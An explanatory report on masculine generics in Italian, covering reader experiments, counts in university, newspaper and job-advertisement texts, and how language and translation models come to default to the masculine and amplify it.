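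In the first experiment, 168 people read sentences with no gender marking. The researchers put an adjective that begins with a vowel before the noun, so the article shortened to *l'*, which hides its gender, as in *Quando finisce di lavorare, l'irremovibile giornalista fa sempre il backup* ("After finishing work, the immovable journalist always makes a backup"). The second experiment, with 104 people, dropped the adjective and used the masculine article, *il giornalista*. In both experiments, readers rated the person's gender on a slider from 0 (certainly a man) to 10 (certainly a woman) and guessed the person's age and education.

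Without gender marking, the average rating was about 4.9, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. With the masculine article, it fell to about 1.8. The rating dropped for all 36 nouns, including those with a strong female stereotype. *Cartomante* ("fortune-teller"), for example, went from 7.3 to 2.5.

If the masculine left a person's gender open, adding *il* should have made no difference. Ducoli and colleagues also tested the narrower view that the masculine has become neutral for prestigious posts because Italians so often use it for women who hold them. The results don't support that view either. Readers rated *il presidente* as only slightly less male than *il gommista* ("the tyre fitter"), even though Giorgia Meloni and other women have asked for the masculine title.

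A rating of 1.8 means only that readers thought the person was probably a man, not that they thought *il presidente* could never be a woman. The choice of nouns also limits the finding. Italians routinely say *la giornalista* for a woman, so a reader who sees *il giornalista* can infer that the writer would have used *la* for a woman. This inference is weaker for *il ministro* or *l'avvocato*, which many people use for women. Of the 36 nouns, *presidente* is the closest to a test of such titles.

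The results of Marenghi and colleagues for singular nouns support the same conclusion. Readers matched *il candidato* with a man in 80% of cases for one description and 69% for the other. They matched *la candidata* with a woman in 66% and 82.5% of cases. On average, readers matched the masculine with a man about as often as they matched the feminine with a woman, roughly 74% of the time. If the masculine singular were less gender-specific than the feminine, its figure should have been lower.

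These results undermine the practice of calling a particular woman *il presidente* on the grounds that the word is neutral. They do not refute the Accademia della Crusca, which defends the masculine plural but generally rejects the masculine singular. The experiments also did not test the masculine singular when it refers to no particular person, as in laws and job advertisements. Ducoli and colleagues asked about "this person", and the candidates in the other experiment were individuals with academic records. A reader of *Il candidato deve firmare* ("The candidate must sign") may also picture a man, but these experiments did not measure how often.

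### Neutral wording and stereotypes

If a masculine article makes readers think of a man, removing it might seem to solve the problem. The first experiment by Ducoli and colleagues suggests otherwise. When the sentence did not show the person's gender, readers relied on the stereotype of the role. The lines that the researchers fitted to their data give approximate ratings for two kinds of role:

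| Role | Neutral wording | Masculine article |
|---|---|---|
| Male stereotype (score 0.2) | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Female stereotype (score 0.8) | 6.7 | 2.1 |

With neutral wording, people still thought that the holder of a typically male job was probably a man and the holder of a typically female job was probably a woman. Removing the grammatical cue did not change their beliefs about the job. The researchers conclude that neutral wording does not counter inequality between women and men.

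Neutral wording did raise the rating for every role, though only slightly for the most male ones, and it brought balanced roles close to the middle of the scale.

Some of the stereotyping was also well founded. For roles with available statistics, ratings correlated at 0.72 with the actual share of women, where 1 would be a perfect match. Readers asked to guess someone's gender from a job are bound to use what they know about the job. They were sometimes wrong, and overestimated, for example, how likely head teachers and tennis players were to be men.

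The ratings of *presidente* show that these beliefs can change. In the first experiment, participants gave the word a far more balanced rating than it had received in the earlier survey, published in 2014. The researchers suggest that this is because women have since held several well-known presidencies, including those of both houses of parliament. The change appeared when the wording was neutral, but readers still pictured a man when they read *il presidente*.

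Some researchers think that neutral wording has another weakness, which is that readers tend to assume people are men when they have no other information about gender. In her picture experiment, Safina found that *un gruppo di cantanti* ("a group of singers") led people to choose the men-only picture 21% of the time, compared with 12% for the masculine plural. That experiment has the problems already mentioned, and the drop in choices of mixed groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

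Marenghi and colleagues report a similar tendency. For *l'aspirante tutor* ("the aspiring mentor"), 39% and 50% of readers chose a man, while 20% and 32.5% chose a woman. But their two descriptions of *i membri del gruppo di ricerca* ("the members of the research group") had very different results. In the description where the men-only group came first on the screen, 25% chose it, compared with 11% in the other. The researchers accept that the order may have influenced the choice.

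Readers may therefore lean slightly towards men by default, but the average of 4.9 in the slider experiment gives little sign of this. Stereotypes are a better-supported explanation for how readers interpret neutral wording.

Paired forms have an advantage because they mention women explicitly. Safina considers them the most effective option, but in her main experiment readers accepted women 92% of the time after both paired forms and neutral wording. She tested only gender-balanced roles. None of these experiments compared the two for plurals such as "lorry drivers", where paired forms contradict the stereotype and neutral wording does not.

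### Readings of the schwa

In Safina's main experiment, the schwa was the only wording after which readers accepted women slightly more often than men. This was partly because the schwa made readers less willing to accept men. The chance of accepting men fell from 93% after the masculine plural to 79% after the schwa, while the chance of accepting women rose from 74% to 83%, an increase that was not significant.

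In the raw figures, readers accepted about 70% of continuations after the schwa and about 85% after the other wordings. Safina rules out that they mistook *ə* for a typing error, because her questionnaire showed that they knew the symbol. She suggests that some readers may have rejected the sentences because they disliked the schwa, and that others may have taken *ə nuotatorə* to mean a group of non-binary swimmers, in which case neither "several women" nor "several men" would fit.

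An experiment by Marenghi and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. In it, 42.5% and 44% of readers matched the plural *lə candidatə* with a group of only non-binary people. Only 7.5% chose the group with a man, a woman and a non-binary person, although that is closest to what many writers mean by the form. In total, 30% and 36% chose one of the three mixed groups. So a writer who uses the schwa to include everyone may lead quite a few readers to think only of non-binary people.

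Readers misunderstood the singular *lə candidatə* in a different way, matching it with a woman (52.5% and 42.5%) more often than with a non-binary person (39% and 32.5%). The authors suggest that *lə* may remind people of the feminine article *la*, and that *ə* looks like the feminine plural ending *-e*. The photographs probably also contributed, since up to 27.5% of participants chose a non-binary person for the plainly feminine *la candidata*.

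In a follow-up about eighteen months later, Marenghi and colleagues replaced the photographs with written labels. Most people then chose "non-binary" for the schwa singular, though "female" was still the most common alternative. The researchers point out that public familiarity with the schwa may have grown in the meantime, so the labels may not be the only reason for the result.

People's opinions of the schwa depended on how they were asked. In a questionnaire after the photograph task, 42.5% of participants said it was appropriate for a group of men, women and non-binary people, and 42.5% said it was not. Yet 62.5% said they were willing to begin an email to such a group with *carə studentə* ("dear students"). Safina also ran a separate questionnaire on symbols like the schwa and examined how activists use them in their posts. She found that people use them mainly in informal writing,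 that younger people use them most, and that there is no shared norm.

### Job titles and perceived status

A woman might reasonably prefer a masculine title, even if it makes strangers expect a man, if it also makes them think more highly of her. In 2012, Merkel, Maass and Frommelt studied whether the masculine form protects Italian women against a loss of status.

In her summary of this research, Safina reports that feminine titles ending in *-essa*, such as *avvocatessa* ("lawyer"), carry a stigma and can make their holders seem less competent or less prestigious, while newer forms such as *avvocata* tend to give a better impression of both competence and prestige. This suggests that much of the loss of status comes from the suffix rather than from using a feminine title, and it gives some psychological support to Alma Sabatini's advice to avoid *-essa*.

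The effect also depends on who is reading. Safina cites Marcato and Thüne (2002), who found that conservatives saw less prestige in feminine titles than liberals did. A lawyer's choice between *avvocato* and *avvocata* may therefore affect clients differently. Even people who favour inclusive language disagree about the masculine title. In Marenghi and colleagues' mostly sympathetic sample, 43.75% considered the sentence *Adesso Serena è un avvocato* ("Serena is now a lawyer") sexist and 43.75% did not.

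These findings do not show whether masculine nouns affect who gets a job. The closest evidence that Safina reviews comes from other languages. In Austrian German, Horvath and Sczesny found that masculine job titles made men seem more suitable for high-status positions, but not for lower-status ones. The difference disappeared when the wording included feminine forms. In English, Stout and Dasgupta found that women felt less motivated to apply when a job text used "he" for everyone. Both studies measured judgements and intentions rather than hiring outcomes, and English in particular marks gender in far fewer words than Italian does.

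The Italian experiments show how people interpret a word when a task requires them to decide something about it. They do not show whether a masculine advertisement reduces the number of women who apply, or whether the title at the top of a woman's CV still influences an employer who has read the CV. To find out, researchers would need to publish advertisements that differ only in wording and count the applications and job offers. Safina proposes a more modest next step, testing whether the schwa in job advertisements makes trans and non-binary readers feel more included.

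## How often masculine generics appear in Italian texts

The effect of masculine generics on readers, and on programs that learn from text, depends partly on how common they are. A computer can quickly count masculine nouns, but the total would include those that refer only to men, such as *senatore* used for a male senator. To count only the generics, someone has to work out whom each writer meant. This is slow, so the careful counts cover fairly small collections of text.

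### One university's documents

The most detailed of these counts comes from GFL-it, a collection of texts that Frenda and colleagues built to test language models. It consists of 35 administrative documents and web pages from the University of Brescia, split into 2,187 short texts. Five paid experts in gender-fair language read them all.

The annotators followed a two-step scheme that Rosola and colleagues had designed for a first version of the corpus, which had 13 documents. They first marked each stretch of text, or *span*, that they considered unfair, and labelled it as overextended, generic-person or incongruous. The labels also cover feminine forms used for everyone, but these are rare. The annotators then wrote at least one alternative for each span and recorded whether each alternative used neutral wording, paired forms, new endings or a mixture.

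One text begins *Per gli iscritti agli anni successivi al primo* ("For those enrolled in years after the first") and describes how some ratings drop in those years. The rewording replaces the marked span, *gli iscritti*, with *le persone iscritte* ("the enrolled people") and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

The annotators marked 4,311 spans in 1,215 texts, so 56% of the texts contained at least one. A span can have two labels, which is why the labels add up to 4,400.

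| Label | Number | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overextended | 3,772 | 85.7% |
| Generic-person | 597 | 13.6% |
| Incongruous | 31 | 0.7% |

In the conference proceedings, Frenda and colleagues give lower totals, with 3,908 spans in 1,206 texts, but the proportions are almost the same.

The share of texts with a marked span is easier to interpret than the number of spans, because annotators can divide the same phrase differently. Rosola and colleagues give the example of a sentence about summer schools meant to attract foreign students (*studenti stranieri*) and help the Brescia students (*gli studenti bresciani*) meet students and teachers from abroad. The five annotators marked 13 spans in this sentence, seven of them distinct. Some marked *agli studenti bresciani* as a single span, while others marked *agli studenti* and *bresciani* separately.

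The five annotators also seem to have disagreed about whether *studenti* is masculine. One changed it to *studenti/esse* every time. The other four left it unchanged in at least one place, and some changed only the article and adjective around it, as if it were an epicene noun. In a university's documents, that decision alone could considerably change the count of masculine generics.

Rosola and colleagues did not calculate how often the annotators agreed. They argue that this would be misleading, because how much text an annotator marks depends on how they would reword it. An annotator who replaces *i docenti* ("the teachers") with *il corpo docenti* ("the teaching staff") must also mark the verb, which becomes singular, while one who keeps the plural can leave the verb unmarked. This is a fair reason not to compare exact spans, but they could still have reported how often all five annotators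 marked something in the same sentence.

Incongruous masculines are rare in the corpus mainly because they can occur only where a text refers to a particular woman. Strategic plans, council reports and forms mostly refer to students, teachers, candidates and office holders, and seldom to a named individual. So finding only 31 cases doesn't show that the university usually gives women feminine titles. To find out, we would also need to know how many times the documents use any title for a woman.

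### Women's titles in newspapers

Newspapers name women much more often. Perra (2025), in *«Il presidente è tornata a dare battaglia»*, used the press section of CORIS, a large corpus of written Italian, to compare 2001–2004 with 2017–2020. Perra searched for a list of singular job titles, read about four lines of context on either side of each, and kept those that referred to women.

Feminine forms made up 65% of the titles used for women in the earlier period (183 of 281) and 87% in the later period (1,584 of 1,822). The change was very uneven, as these examples show. Each cell gives the number of feminine forms, then the number of masculine forms used for women.

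| Title | 2001–2004 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| *ministra* / *ministro* (minister) | 3 / 22 | 274 / 30 |
| *sindaca* / *sindaco* (mayor) | 0 / 9 | 260 / 50 |
| *assessora* / *assessore* (member of a local executive) | 0 / 24 | 13 / 29 |
| *avvocata* or *avvocatessa* / *avvocato* (lawyer) | 1 / 5 | 34 / 38 |
| *direttrice* / *direttore* (director) | 28 / 8 | 95 / 29 |

*Ministra* rose from 12% to 90% of references to women ministers, while *direttrice* stayed at just under 80%. Prestige may explain some of the remaining masculine forms. Of the 29 uses of *direttore* for a woman in the later period, 16 came with words such as *generale* or *esecutivo*, whereas *direttrice* often referred to the head of a school, a magazine or a dance company.

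A few famous people can also influence such counts. All 92 examples of *cancelliera* ("chancellor") refer to Angela Merkel. Without them, the feminine share in the later period would still be 86%.

Perra also found that the masculine was more common when the sentence already showed that the person was a woman. Among the more frequent titles in the later period, about 25% were masculine when the woman's full name followed, compared with about 8% when the title stood alone. Writers may feel less need for a feminine title if the name already shows the person's gender.

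The words around a masculine title do not always agree with it in gender. Perra's article takes its name from the sentence *il presidente è tornata a dare battaglia* ("the president has returned to the fight"), which has a masculine subject and a feminine participle. The sentence refers to a woman, Lucia Annunziata, and a reader who didn't know that might think the participle was a mistake.

For *A dieci anni da Donne, grammatica e media*, Bachis and Mondani read the first three pages of *Corriere della Sera*, *la Repubblica* and *La Stampa* every day from 2 January to 1 March 2024. They counted 1,097 feminine titles for women and 23 masculine ones, so 98% were feminine. Several of the 23 were in quotations, including one from a document from Giorgia Meloni's office. The earlier study's figure was 87%, but the two studies used different newspapers, pages and lists of titles, so the gap may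 not be entirely due to change over time.

Newspapers may not reflect how Italians speak. Perra also surveyed 100 people and concluded that feminine titles were still some way from what the average speaker preferred.

### Mixed groups and unknown people in the news

Although these newspapers almost always wrote *la ministra*, Bachis and Mondani estimate that they used the masculine for about two thirds of references to mixed groups or to people of unknown gender. The share was about the same in 180 evening news bulletins from the same two months. In both, the remaining references were mostly neutral. The bulletins contained only about 30 paired forms, and all but a couple came from interviews and speeches rather than from the newsreaders.

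This is close to the usage that the Accademia della Crusca defends, with feminine titles for individual women and the masculine plural for groups. It also means that the trend in titles is weak evidence of the trend in masculine generics as a whole.

The same person may also use both kinds of wording. President Sergio Mattarella thanked *le donne e gli uomini* ("the women and men") of the police a week after he had called student protesters *i ragazzi* ("the kids") when commenting on police violence against them.

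Bachis and Mondani did not publish exact percentages because too many cases depended on their own judgement. For example, the news at the time frequently used the phrase *la protesta dei trattori* ("the tractors' protest"), in which *trattori* could refer to the farmers or to their vehicles. If it meant the farmers, it was arguably an alternative to the masculine *agricoltori*.

Other cases required facts that the text did not give. When a guest on a news programme spoke of *tutti gli altri dissidenti e prigionieri politici russi* ("all the other Russian dissidents and political prisoners"), viewers could not tell whether any of them were women. Bachis and Mondani think such cases are the most important to reword. By contrast, everyone knows that *i russi* ("the Russians") includes women.

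### Job advertisements

Job advertisements avoid some of this uncertainty because nobody yet knows who will get the job. If the employer is obeying Italian law, which forbids discrimination in hiring, a masculine noun for the post is a generic-person masculine.

For *Gender fair strategies in job advertisements in Italy*, Perra (2026) collected 240 advertisements from the website Indeed in April and May 2024, 80 each from the Milan, Rome and Naples areas. Of these, 128 (53%) contained at least one masculine form, such as *cuoco* ("cook") or *un manager*, where only the article is masculine. Many advertisements mixed strategies, for example using the masculine in one line and *la persona selezionata* ("the selected person") in another.

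Perra compares these results with a study by Chiara Nardone of 483 advertisements from 2014–2016. Shortened paired forms such as *candidato/a* appeared in 18% of the older advertisements and 26% of the newer ones. Full paired forms such as *operatore/operatrice* remained rare, falling from 7% to 5%. Five of the 2024 advertisements used new endings, such as *addett\** for an office or shop assistant.

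It is less clear whether use of the masculine has changed, since Perra gives no figure for it from 2014–2016. The only earlier figures are Alma Sabatini's from the 1980s. She classified 748 advertisements and found that 34% were clearly aimed at men, 2% at women and 20% at both, while the other 44% used a masculine that could be read either way. Sabatini put each advertisement in one category, but Perra counted every advertisement with at least one masculine form, so Perra's 53% can't be compared with Sabatini's 34% or 44% to show a rise or fall.

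### Counting by computer

All these counts depended on people reading the text. For a much larger study, *Emerging trends in gender-specific occupational titles in Italian newspapers*, Cassotti, Iovine and colleagues (2021) used software to search about 3.5 billion words and punctuation marks from *L'Unità* and *La Stampa*, published between 1948 and 2005. For each of 35 job titles, they calculated how common the feminine form was relative to the masculine in each year. The feminine became relatively more common for 22 titles, including *direttrice* and *scienziata* ("scientist"), and less common for 11.

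However, this method counts words without establishing whom they refer to. *Direttrice* could become more common because newspapers stopped calling women *direttore*, or because more women became directors. The feminine *infermiera* ("nurse") became less common relative to *infermiere*, which the researchers connect with the profession opening to men in 1971. They also left out all plurals, partly because the masculine plural is the default in Italian. Their study therefore excludes the overextended masculine, the most common type in the Brescia documents.

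A program that could recognise masculine generics would make large counts possible. Mainardi (2024) trained several classifiers, programs that sort sentences into categories, for *Identifying masculine generics in Italian*, a student pilot project at the University of Bologna. The sentences came from GeNTE, a set of European Parliament sentences in English with gendered and gender-neutral Italian translations. Mainardi used 1,125 masculine sentences as examples of masculine generics, and 1,125 neutral and 375 feminine sentences as examples without them.

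The best classifier was a neural network that represented each word by numbers based on the contexts in which it usually appears. It sorted 473 of 525 test sentences correctly, or 90%. It missed 24 of the 236 masculine sentences and wrongly flagged 28 of the 289 others. Four of the twelve combinations that Mainardi tried never flagged any sentence, which still gave them a score of 55%.

The classifier learned to detect masculine marking, so the 90% does not show that it can tell a generic masculine from an ordinary one. About a third of its masculine examples appear to be translations of English sentences that identify a man, since GeNTE includes sentences such as one addressed to "Mr Schreyer". Training did not require the classifier to distinguish *i senatori* meaning a group of men from *i senatori* meaning senators of any gender, because both counted as correct answers.

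That may be enough for Mainardi's intended task of finding machine translations that need rewording. If the English sentence leaves everyone's gender open, any masculine word for a person in the Italian translation must be generic. But an ordinary Italian newspaper article has no English original, so the program would have to work out who the senators were from the rest of the article or from knowledge of the world. Mainardi had not yet tested the classifier on real-world text, and warns that it might fail on sentences that mix masculine and feminine forms.

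Word lists also miss some cases. For the first version of the Brescia corpus, Rosola and colleagues gave their annotators a list of job titles and other likely words, based on Sabatini's. Words from the list appeared in 409 of the 1,024 sentences, while the annotators marked something in 422, so at least 13 of the marked sentences contained no word from the list.

None of these studies counts masculine generics in a large Italian corpus used to train language models. The Brescia figures can't replace such a count, because administrative documents constantly refer to students, staff and candidates as groups. The web text used to train models also includes fiction, product reviews and personal messages, in which people often write about themselves or someone they know.

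Generics are only some of the masculine forms that a model encounters. In Perra's newspaper sample for 2017–2020, 8,247 titles referred to men, while only 238 masculine titles referred to women. Much of the imbalance in those titles came from how often the newspapers wrote about men, and it would have remained even if they had given every woman a feminine title.

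## How a model turns a frequent masculine into a default

The annotators of the Brescia documents had to work out whom each writer meant before they could label a masculine form as generic. Nobody does this for the huge amounts of text used to train a language model, so the model receives only the words.

At each point in a text, the program assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the word the writer used slightly more probable in similar contexts. (Programs also work with pieces of words, but this makes little difference here.) A translation program learns the same way, except that it also receives the sentence to translate.

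Suppose one newspaper writes *i senatori hanno votato* ("the senators voted") about ten men, and another writes it about six men and four women. Training on either sentence raises the probability of *senatori* by about the same amount, and the second sentence does not raise the probability of *senatrici*, even though it refers to four women. Unless the surrounding text differs, the model cannot learn that the second masculine was generic. Using the masculine for mixed groups therefore makes masculine forms more common in the training text than references to men alone.

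Frequency probably isn't the whole explanation for a model's default. In *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019), an English model defaulted to "he" unless it had enough evidence that the person was a woman, and "he" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in its training text. But the model's default between singular and plural was the rarer of the two.

The Italian word counts in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a study of speech translation, cannot explain why a program chose the masculine in some cases and the feminine in others, because the masculine was more common in the training data for nearly every word. It was the more common form in 179 of the 191 cases where the program chose the masculine, and in 105 of the 118 where it chose the feminine.

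### How one choice fixes the other endings

The sentence "The student was tired" has two conventional Italian translations, *Lo studente era stanco* and *La studentessa era stanca*. A program that writes from left to right has to choose between *lo* and *la* before it writes the noun, and that choice in effect decides the gender of the noun and the adjective too. After *lo*, the masculine *studente* is far more probable than *studentessa*, because Italians almost never put *lo* before a feminine noun. After *lo studente era*, *stanco* is likewise far more probable than *stanca*.

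Agreement does not itself make the masculine more likely. If the program starts with *lo* 70% of the time, about 70% of its translations will be masculine throughout. But the program will rarely switch to the feminine later in the sentence, and a translation with the wrong gender will still be grammatical Italian.

In *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022) tested two small programs that translated English speech into Italian. They looked at groups of words that have to agree, such as a noun with its article and adjective. The programs had learned agreement very well, mixing genders within a group in only 0.7% and 1.5% of the cases that the automatic test could score. But when the whole group should have been feminine, it came out entirely masculine 51% and 44% of the time.

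### Choosing the likeliest form

The way a program turns its probabilities into a choice can make its output more skewed than its training text. Suppose that "the student" appears in 100 training sentences that don't reveal the student's gender, and that human translators wrote *lo studente* in 70 of them and *la studentessa* in 30, perhaps because they knew more about the student from the rest of the document. A well-trained program would give the masculine a probability of 0.7 and the feminine 0.3.

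If the program always picks the most likely form, it will write *lo studente* every time, and the masculine share will rise from 70% in the data to 100% in the output.

The program can instead *sample*, which means drawing a form at random according to the probabilities. Most systems that sample have a setting called *temperature*, written T, which controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier form. To apply it, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

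masculine share = 0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

| Temperature | Masculine share of the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% |

At a temperature (T) of 1, the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of the masculine, or about 2.3 to 1. Lowering T to 0.2 raises the 7-to-3 odds to the fifth power (1/0.2 = 5), which makes them about 69 to 1.

Researchers call this *amplification*, because the output is more skewed than the data. Even if the translators had written the masculine in only 51 of the 100 sentences, a program that always picked the most likely form would write it in all 100. The program would make the same calculation whether or not readers take *lo studente* to be neutral.

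The formula does not favour the masculine as such. If 70 of 100 translations of "the nurse" were *l'infermiera*, the same program would use *l'infermiera* every time. Amplification can therefore produce stereotyped choices as well as a masculine default, depending on which form is more common for each role. It also makes rare wordings rarer. A neutral phrase such as *chi studia* ("those who study") could be good Italian and still almost never appear in the output, because it is never the most likely option.

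The best direct evidence of amplification comes from other languages. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared sampling with *beam search*, a method that keeps several partial translations and returns the most probable one it finds. In translations from German into English, sampling recovered 35% of the instances of "she" in the human translations, and beam search 4%. Beam search sometimes replaced "she" with a male pronoun but never did the reverse.

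That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. To make the two systems equal in overall quality, the researchers stopped training the beam-search system after a third of one pass through the data, so the shorter training may explain some of the missing women. But fully trained systems also moved towards the more common gender as the temperature fell. In translations into German, the more common gender was the feminine, because *sie* can mean "they" and "you" as well as "she".

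In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) found that translation programs often produce the right gender and then discard it. They kept 20 candidate translations of each sentence and picked one whose gender matched the English pronoun, instead of the one with the highest probability. Accuracy rose from 46% to 64% in Spanish and from 59% to 74% in German. More than a third of the Spanish sentences were still wrong, so the choice between candidates is only part of the problem.

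If a model has not learned a balance between masculine and feminine forms, sampling from it will not produce one. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, drew 128 translations of "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair" in each of four languages: Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. The standard version of each program made the mechanic masculine in every translation. Their sampling method excludes very improbable words, which may have removed a few feminine forms, but the learned probability of the masculine must still have been much higher than 70%.

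A method for removing gender associations from the translation programs' representations of occupations switched the Ukrainian default for "mechanic" from masculine in every translation to feminine in every translation.

### A test with and without gender cues

To find out how strong the default is in Italian, researchers need English sentences in which they control the clues to a person's gender. The usual source is WinoMT, a set of 3,888 sentences that Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer compiled from two earlier collections for *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019). Each sentence mentions someone by occupation or role and includes a pronoun that refers to that person, as in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". The nurse is giving the help, so "her" must refer to the doctor, and a correct Italian translation needs *la dottoressa* or another feminine form.

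To score a translation, one program finds the Italian word that corresponds to "doctor" and another identifies its gender. Across all the languages Stanovsky and colleagues studied, the software's results matched human judgements 87% of the time, while the human judges matched each other 90% of the time. Italian poses a particular difficulty because the article *l'* can be masculine or feminine, as in *l'analista* ("the analyst").

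In a 2019 test, four commercial translation services gave the right gender in only 39% to 42% of the Italian translations. Adding "pretty" before the women's occupations and "handsome" before the men's raised Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish from 53% to 64%. The pronouns already showed each person's gender, so the program evidently relied more on the stereotyped adjectives than on the grammar.

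A score of this kind does not show whether a program used the pronoun, because a program that ignores "she" and always makes nurses feminine will get every female nurse right. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) therefore introduced *minimal pair accuracy*. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". A program gets credit only if it writes *la bibliotecaria* for the first and *il bibliotecario* for the second.

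On this measure, a program that gave each occupation a fixed gender would score zero, though it would get about half the sentences right. A program that tossed a coin for every sentence would score about 25%. The three older English-to-Italian programs in the 2025 study scored 6.1%, 30.2% and 38.5%.

Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, added a test with no gender cue by rewriting the WinoMT sentences with "they". For example, "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair" became "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". Neither gender could be scored as correct, so they counted how often the Italian noun was masculine or feminine, a measure they call *prior bias*.

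They tested three language models of the same size. Llama2 is a general-purpose model. TowerBase is Llama2 after further training on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after *instruction tuning*, which is training on example requests paired with good responses, in this case mostly about translation.

| Result in Italian | Llama2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
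|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine when the English had "they" | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |
| Both sentences of a pair correct | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Correct when the English had "he" | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Correct when the English had "she" | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |

WinoMT contains roughly equal numbers of sentences about typically male and typically female occupations, according to US employment statistics. A program that relied only on occupational stereotypes would therefore use the masculine about half the time when it had no gender cue. Llama2 and TowerBase used it 85% of the time, so they must have used it for many typically female occupations too, which suggests a masculine default in addition to any stereotyping.

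Llama2 also defaulted to the masculine despite clear evidence for the feminine. For typically female occupations with the pronoun "she", where both the stereotype and the grammar favour the feminine, it used the feminine only 39.5% of the time. For typically male occupations with "she", it did so 9.9% of the time.

When the English pronoun changed from "they" to "she", the feminine share of Llama2's translations rose from about 15% to at least 23%. For TowerInstruct it rose from about 25% to at least 52%, so instruction tuning seems to have weakened the masculine default and made the model respond more to the pronoun.

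However, TowerInstruct was less accurate than the other two models when the pronoun was "he", and Manna and colleagues describe the change as a redistribution rather than a uniform improvement. It also relied less on stereotypes. About three quarters of the pairs that Llama2 and TowerBase got right involved typically female occupations, and neither model ever translated "mechanic" as *la meccanica*. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost equally between typically female and typically male occupations.

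*La meccanica* is a hard case because it is also the ordinary Italian word for mechanics, the branch of physics. The phrase may appear thousands of times in a model's training data without once referring to a woman.

Manna and colleagues do not say whether the models always chose the most likely word or sampled, and they did not count the masculine forms in the training text. The 85% therefore shows a strong default, but not how much of it came from amplification. If the training text already used the masculine for 85% of such people, the models would only have reproduced that rate.

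The results have other limits. The software could not assign a gender to 9.4% of Llama2's translations of the regular WinoMT sentences, 10.3% of TowerBase's and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's. Unclassified translations count as errors in the accuracy figures but are left out of the figures for "they". Manna and colleagues say that their general conclusions would hold even if every unclassified translation were correct. The test also recognises only masculine and feminine, so a neutral translation of "they", arguably the best response, gets no credit.

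All three models are small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and are several generations behind the best systems of late 2026. But TowerInstruct specializes in translation and matched GPT-4, a much larger model, on several translation tests. Larger and newer systems also did not always do better within the two studies. One of the older programs scored 38.5% on the pairs, slightly above TowerInstruct. Manna and colleagues also show two translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025, in which a housekeeper called "he" became *la governante* and a farmer called "she" became *il contadino*, but two chosen examples don't establish how often a newer system makes such mistakes.

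### Attention to the pronoun

A model could write *il meccanico* for a woman because it failed to connect "she" with the mechanic, or because it made the connection but the masculine default was stronger. To find out which, Manna and colleagues looked at *attention*, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier word contributes when the model processes or writes a new one. Each of the three models has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, and every head assigns its own weights to the earlier words. The researchers recorded the weight on the English pronoun as the model wrote the Italian article and noun.

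Feminine pronouns generally received more weight than masculine ones. The researchers think this is because a feminine pronoun has to override the model's default, whereas the model would probably write the masculine for a man anyway. The older programs in their 2025 study showed a similar difference.

Two attention heads in the middle of the network stood out. In one, the average weight on "she" or "her" was 0.11 in Llama2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. In the other, it was 0.12 in Llama2 and 0.16 in both Tower models. When the models wrote the noun for the other person in the sentence, the weight on the pronoun was 0.04 or less in both heads, so they were not responding to just any occupation.

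Most of the increase came between Llama2 and TowerBase, but translations improved only with TowerInstruct. The researchers conclude that the extra training on translations helped the model pick up the pronoun, and that instruction tuning then helped it use that information.

This account is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. A head can give a word a lot of weight without affecting the output. Testing the explanation would require changing the activity of these heads and seeing whether the Italian noun changed gender. The analysis also covered only pairs that the models had translated correctly, 195 for each model, so it can't show what happened inside the models when they wrote *il meccanico* for a woman. It remains unclear which part of instruction tuning made the difference.

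### When output becomes training data

People publish machine-written Italian on websites, and developers collect text from those sites to train new models. If the model that wrote this Italian overuses the masculine, the new models will learn from text that uses it more often than people do.

The masculine share could grow quickly if programs learned from each other's output. In the invented example, a program that learned from 70% masculine text produces 84.5% masculine text at a temperature of 0.5. At the same temperature, a second program that learned only from that output would produce 96.7%, and a third that learned only from the second's output would produce 99.9%. At a temperature of 1, the share would stay at about 70%, because sampling at that temperature reproduces the learned proportions.

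Human text slows the process down. If each new program learns from equal amounts of the original human text and the previous program's output, still generated at a temperature of 0.5, the masculine share of the training text levels off at about 83%. The output is then about 96% masculine, but the human half always keeps some feminine forms in the training text.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this kind of feedback in English. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 short professional biographies written by people. They then had the model write its own versions, each starting with the first 30 words or word pieces of a real biography, and trained it further on these versions. They ran this cycle five times.

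Before the first round and after each one, the model had to choose the right occupation for real biographies from two similar options, such as nurse and physician. A score measured how much its success depended on whether the biography was about a man or a woman. The score rose from 13.18 before the first round to 20.37 after the fourth, then fell to 19.38 after the fifth. The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, so the feedback strengthened associations already present in the original biographies.

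Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias can grow before the usual signs of deterioration appear, because the model kept getting better at predicting its training text. But they measured this on the text used in each round, which the model had largely written and which may have been easier to predict. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 42% to 32% over the same five rounds, so the damage was not confined to gender.

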